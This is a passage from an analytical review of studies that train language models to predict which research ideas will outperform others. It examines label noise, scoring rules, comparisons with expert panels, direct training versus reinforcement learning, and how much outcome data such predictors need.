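Clerical errors also make some labels wrong. Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract results from papers, and its most common mistake was to treat higher scores as better on measures where lower is better. Sixteen students checked the test set, and others then rechecked samples of 400 examples in four rounds. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11 percent in the first round to 2.5 percent in the last. Nobody checked the 6,000 training labels by hand, so their error rate is probably at least the 11 percent that remained in the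 test set after the students' check. Combined with a 15 percent flip rate from run-to-run noise, an 11 percent error rate would make about 23 percent of the training labels wrong.

Neither voting nor dropping close pairs removes a bias towards new methods. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, and they seldom publish a method that loses. In the test set of Mule and colleagues, the newer idea won 55 percent of pairs, the older one won 21 percent, and the rest had the same publication year. Picking the newer idea, and guessing at random when the years matched, would have been right about 67 percent of the time. The trained model beat this rule by only about ten points. It had learned more than the rule, though, because it was right on 70 percent of the pairs that the older idea won and 85 percent of those that the newer one won. Wen and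 colleagues found that their model's accuracy depended little on which idea was newer.

### Scores below 50 percent

Requiring the right answer with the two ideas shown in both orders makes untrained models look worse than they are, because a model that always picks the first idea is right half the time but scores zero. The smallest model that Tong and colleagues trained scored 5.3 percent before training and 61.9 percent afterwards. It was no worse than guessing at the start, and much of its gain came from learning to give the same answer in both orders.

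Ordinary accuracy equals the score plus half the share of pairs on which the model changed its answer. The trained models of Mule and colleagues changed their answers on fewer than 15 percent of pairs, so their best score of 77.1 percent means an ordinary accuracy between 77 and 85 percent.

The same correction applies to the untrained models. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9 percent before training, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. That would be true if the model almost always stuck to its choice. If it changed its answer on 30 percent of pairs, its ordinary accuracy was already about 67 percent, and training on 6,000 pairs improved its accuracy by less than the rise from 52 to 77 percent suggests.

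### How strong the evidence against the experts is

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave each group between 6 and 12 pairs. Most of the researchers had published on their topic, and the group spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The groups' majority votes were right on 22 of the 45 pairs, and the trained model was right on 29. The 95 percent intervals for accuracy run from 35 to 63 percent for the experts and from 50 to 77 percent for the model.

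These intervals overlap a lot. How likely the gap is to be due to chance depends on how many pairs the model and the experts disagreed on, which the paper doesn't give. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 23 pairs, with the model right on 15 and the experts on 8. Two equally good predictors would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about 160 pairs. But the scoring rule favours the experts, because they answered each pair once, while the model had to be right with the pair shown in both orders.

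The panel is better evidence that these experts had little skill at the task. When Wen and colleagues kept only the most accurate researcher on each topic, the experts' score rose to 60 percent. But they chose those researchers using the same 45 pairs, and choosing the best of five coin-tossers on each topic in the same way would give a score of about 69 percent. The researchers agreed with their own group's majority 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for coin-tossers. Even so, with a 15 percent flip rate, the upper end of the experts' interval corresponds to a true accuracy of 69 percent.

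A smaller test comes closer to how a laboratory would use such a model. It used unpublished ideas from a study in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The model correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases, or 64 percent (interval 47 to 78 percent).

Gong and colleagues have stronger evidence that trained models outperformed their experts, though it concerns journals, not experiments. They asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to place the pitches in tiers, with about three ratings per pitch. Individual experts were right 36 percent of the time. Their majority vote had a clear winner on 89 pitches and was right on 37 of them. A combination of two trained models correctly placed 32 of the 89 that the vote got wrong. If the combination was as accurate on those 89 as on all 120 pitches, where it scored 61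 percent, the vote was right on about 15 that the combination got wrong. If the two were equally good predictors, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 15 would occur only about one time in 50.

Much of that lead may come from learning where the tiers begin and end. When Gong and colleagues asked models which of two pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-4.1 was right on 76 percent of 300 pairs before training and 84 percent after training on the 4,479 examples. Other untrained models scored between 74 and 79 percent on pairs, but untrained models averaged only 31 percent when naming the tier. They ranked ideas fairly well but were too strict or too lenient when assigning tiers. Research judgment only requires a ranking, so the eight-point gain is the more relevant result. Nobody gave the experts the same pairs, so we can't tell whether they would also have done much better at ranking than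 at naming tiers.

### Direct training and reinforcement learning

Wen and colleagues reached 77.0 percent by training GPT-4.1 to produce the label without reasoning first. When they trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that led to the right answer, it scored 48 percent, slightly below its score before training. They suspect that a model that scores near chance often reaches the right answer through bad arguments, so imitating those arguments teaches it little.

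Reinforcement learning avoids this by rewarding the answer without constraining the reasoning. Mule and colleagues compared it with direct training on the same eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. Direct training scored 77.1 percent, and four versions of reinforcement learning scored between 68.9 and 72.7 percent. One likely reason is that direct training learns something from every pair, while reinforcement learning learns nothing from a pair if all the sampled answers earn the same reward. Mule and colleagues sampled four answers per pair. If each answer were right 75 percent of the time, independently, all four would earn the same reward for about a third of the pairs. The real share is probably higher because answers to the same question tend to agree.

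The ranking was less clear on unfamiliar data. On the test set of Wen and colleagues, the directly trained Qwen3-8B scored 63.4 percent and the versions trained by reinforcement learning scored between 56.5 and 67.5. On 705 pairs from fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis, with the close pairs kept in, direct training scored 45.7 percent and the others between 41.1 and 49.1. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce judgment that transfers a little better, but its versions differ from each other as much as they differ from direct training. The written reasoning also wasn't always useful, and one version ended up writing answers of nine tokens (words or parts of words) with no reasoning.

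Gong and colleagues report a much larger gap, with 40.3 percent for reinforcement learning and 55.0 to 59.2 percent for direct training. The two methods started from different versions of the models, so the comparison is not clean. The reward may also have caused part of the gap. It was 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, so a model that couldn't distinguish the tiers would average 0.40 by naming a middle tier and 0.33 by naming the top or bottom one. This encourages cautious answers, while the test counted only exact matches. Direct training also needed far less computing. It took about an hour on one processor for the smallest model, compared with most of a week on eight for reinforcement learning.

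Direct training is the sensible starting point for a laboratory with a few thousand outcomes. Tong and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether direct training would have needed fewer than 720,341 pairs.

### What the model already knew

The same outcomes can be enough for one model and far too few for another. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on their 6,000 pairs, and its score rose only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent. They suspect that it reasons less well and knows too little about recent research, because its knowledge ended in September 2021 and the test concerned ideas from after June 2024. Model size is a poor guide to how many outcomes a model needs. Mule and colleagues' training pairs brought Qwen3-8B to 77.1 percent but Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size, to only 56.5 percent.

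A good prior can also come from other people's judgments. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fitted a general rule that weighs six criteria, such as novelty and importance, then adapted it to individual quantum researchers using 15 comparisons from each. Fifteen can be enough because the system only has to learn how each researcher differs from the general rule. However, it learns the researcher's preferences, which may not match experimental results.

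Older outcomes are also less useful for training. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management studies from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on studies published after June 2025. It scored 46.7 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on recent studies. The older training set was about a quarter smaller, with 3,368 examples, but this probably explains little of the loss. Even if the gap between the model's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy shrank in inverse proportion to the number of examples, the size difference could explain the whole drop only if the best achievable accuracy were about 93 percent, which is implausible with such noisy labels. The model trained on older studies placed about 50 percent too many studies in the top tier, apparently because the leading journals had become more selective.

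It still did better than the experts' majority vote, so records at least five years old had kept much of their value. That is encouraging for a laboratory worried that its old results are out of date, but preferences at management journals probably change more slowly than what works in machine learning.

### Comparing the sizes with the estimates

Only Wen and colleagues' expert panel can be compared directly with the crossover estimates. Suppose the experts were guessing, the best rule is right 85 percent of the time, and a quarter of the training labels are wrong. The formulas then predict that a learner would overtake the experts after 1,100 to 3,300 outcomes if effective complexity is 100, and after 11,000 to 33,000 if it is 1,000. If 6,000 outcomes were enough, effective complexity was at most about 180 by the pessimistic formula and 530 by the optimistic one. If the experts were instead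 right 69 percent of the time, these limits fall to about 40 and 240.

The result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it. Experts who are barely better than chance are the easiest to overtake, and none of the four studies includes experts who were right near 80 percent of the time, where the estimates reach 160,000 outcomes for an effective complexity of 100. The model may also have overtaken the experts long before it was trained on all 6,000 pairs.

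Mule and colleagues had no human panel, so we can't tell whether their 10,619 pairs are enough to surpass expert judgment. The pairs also contain less information than 10,619 independent comparisons would, because they come from fewer than 2,900 ideas.

Learning curves would be much more informative about effective complexity. Wen and colleagues, Mule and colleagues, and Gong and colleagues don't report one among their main results. Tong and colleagues do report one and describe it as approximately log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points. They don't state the intermediate scores. If their four-billion-parameter model had still scored 58.1 percent, its starting score, after 1,000 pairs, it would have gained about two points per doubling to reach 77.3 percent. At that rate, another ten points would take about 32 times as much data.

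However, their curve follows a single training run. A model halfway through a run has not yet had the final small adjustments that usually improve accuracy, so it may score lower than a model trained from start to finish on half the data. Tong and colleagues' separate models, trained only on the 75,530 computer science pairs, give a better comparison.

| Model | Computer science test, 75,530 pairs | Computer science test, all 720,341 pairs | Whole test, 75,530 pairs | Whole test, all 720,341 pairs |
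|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.4% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82.7% | 83.5% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.5% | 82.7% | 81.8% | 81.5% |

The two Qwen3 models gained from the additional pairs, mainly in the fields those pairs came from. The two Qwen2.5 models did about as well with a tenth of the data, even in fields they had not been trained on. This suggests that these models had already learned most of what titles and abstracts reveal about citations, and it doesn't fit a steady gain with every doubling of the data.

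This gives a rough limit on effective complexity. With 1,000 test pairs, a true gain of more than about two points for Qwen2.5-32B would be surprising. If a tenth of the training labels were wrong, effective complexity would be at most about 40 by the pessimistic formula and 1,100 by the optimistic one. The calculation treats the computer science pairs as a random sample of the whole, which they aren't. It also concerns citations, whereas experimental results may depend on more details and so take more data to learn.

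The missing curve of accuracy against number of experimental results would be easy to produce. Mule and colleagues have released their dataset, and their best model needed only one pass through it. Training the same model on random samples of about 1,300, 2,700 and 5,300 pairs, several times each, would show whether accuracy was still rising at 10,619 pairs. The 869 test pairs are enough to distinguish a steep curve from a flat one, since each score would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, or somewhat more because pairs share ideas.
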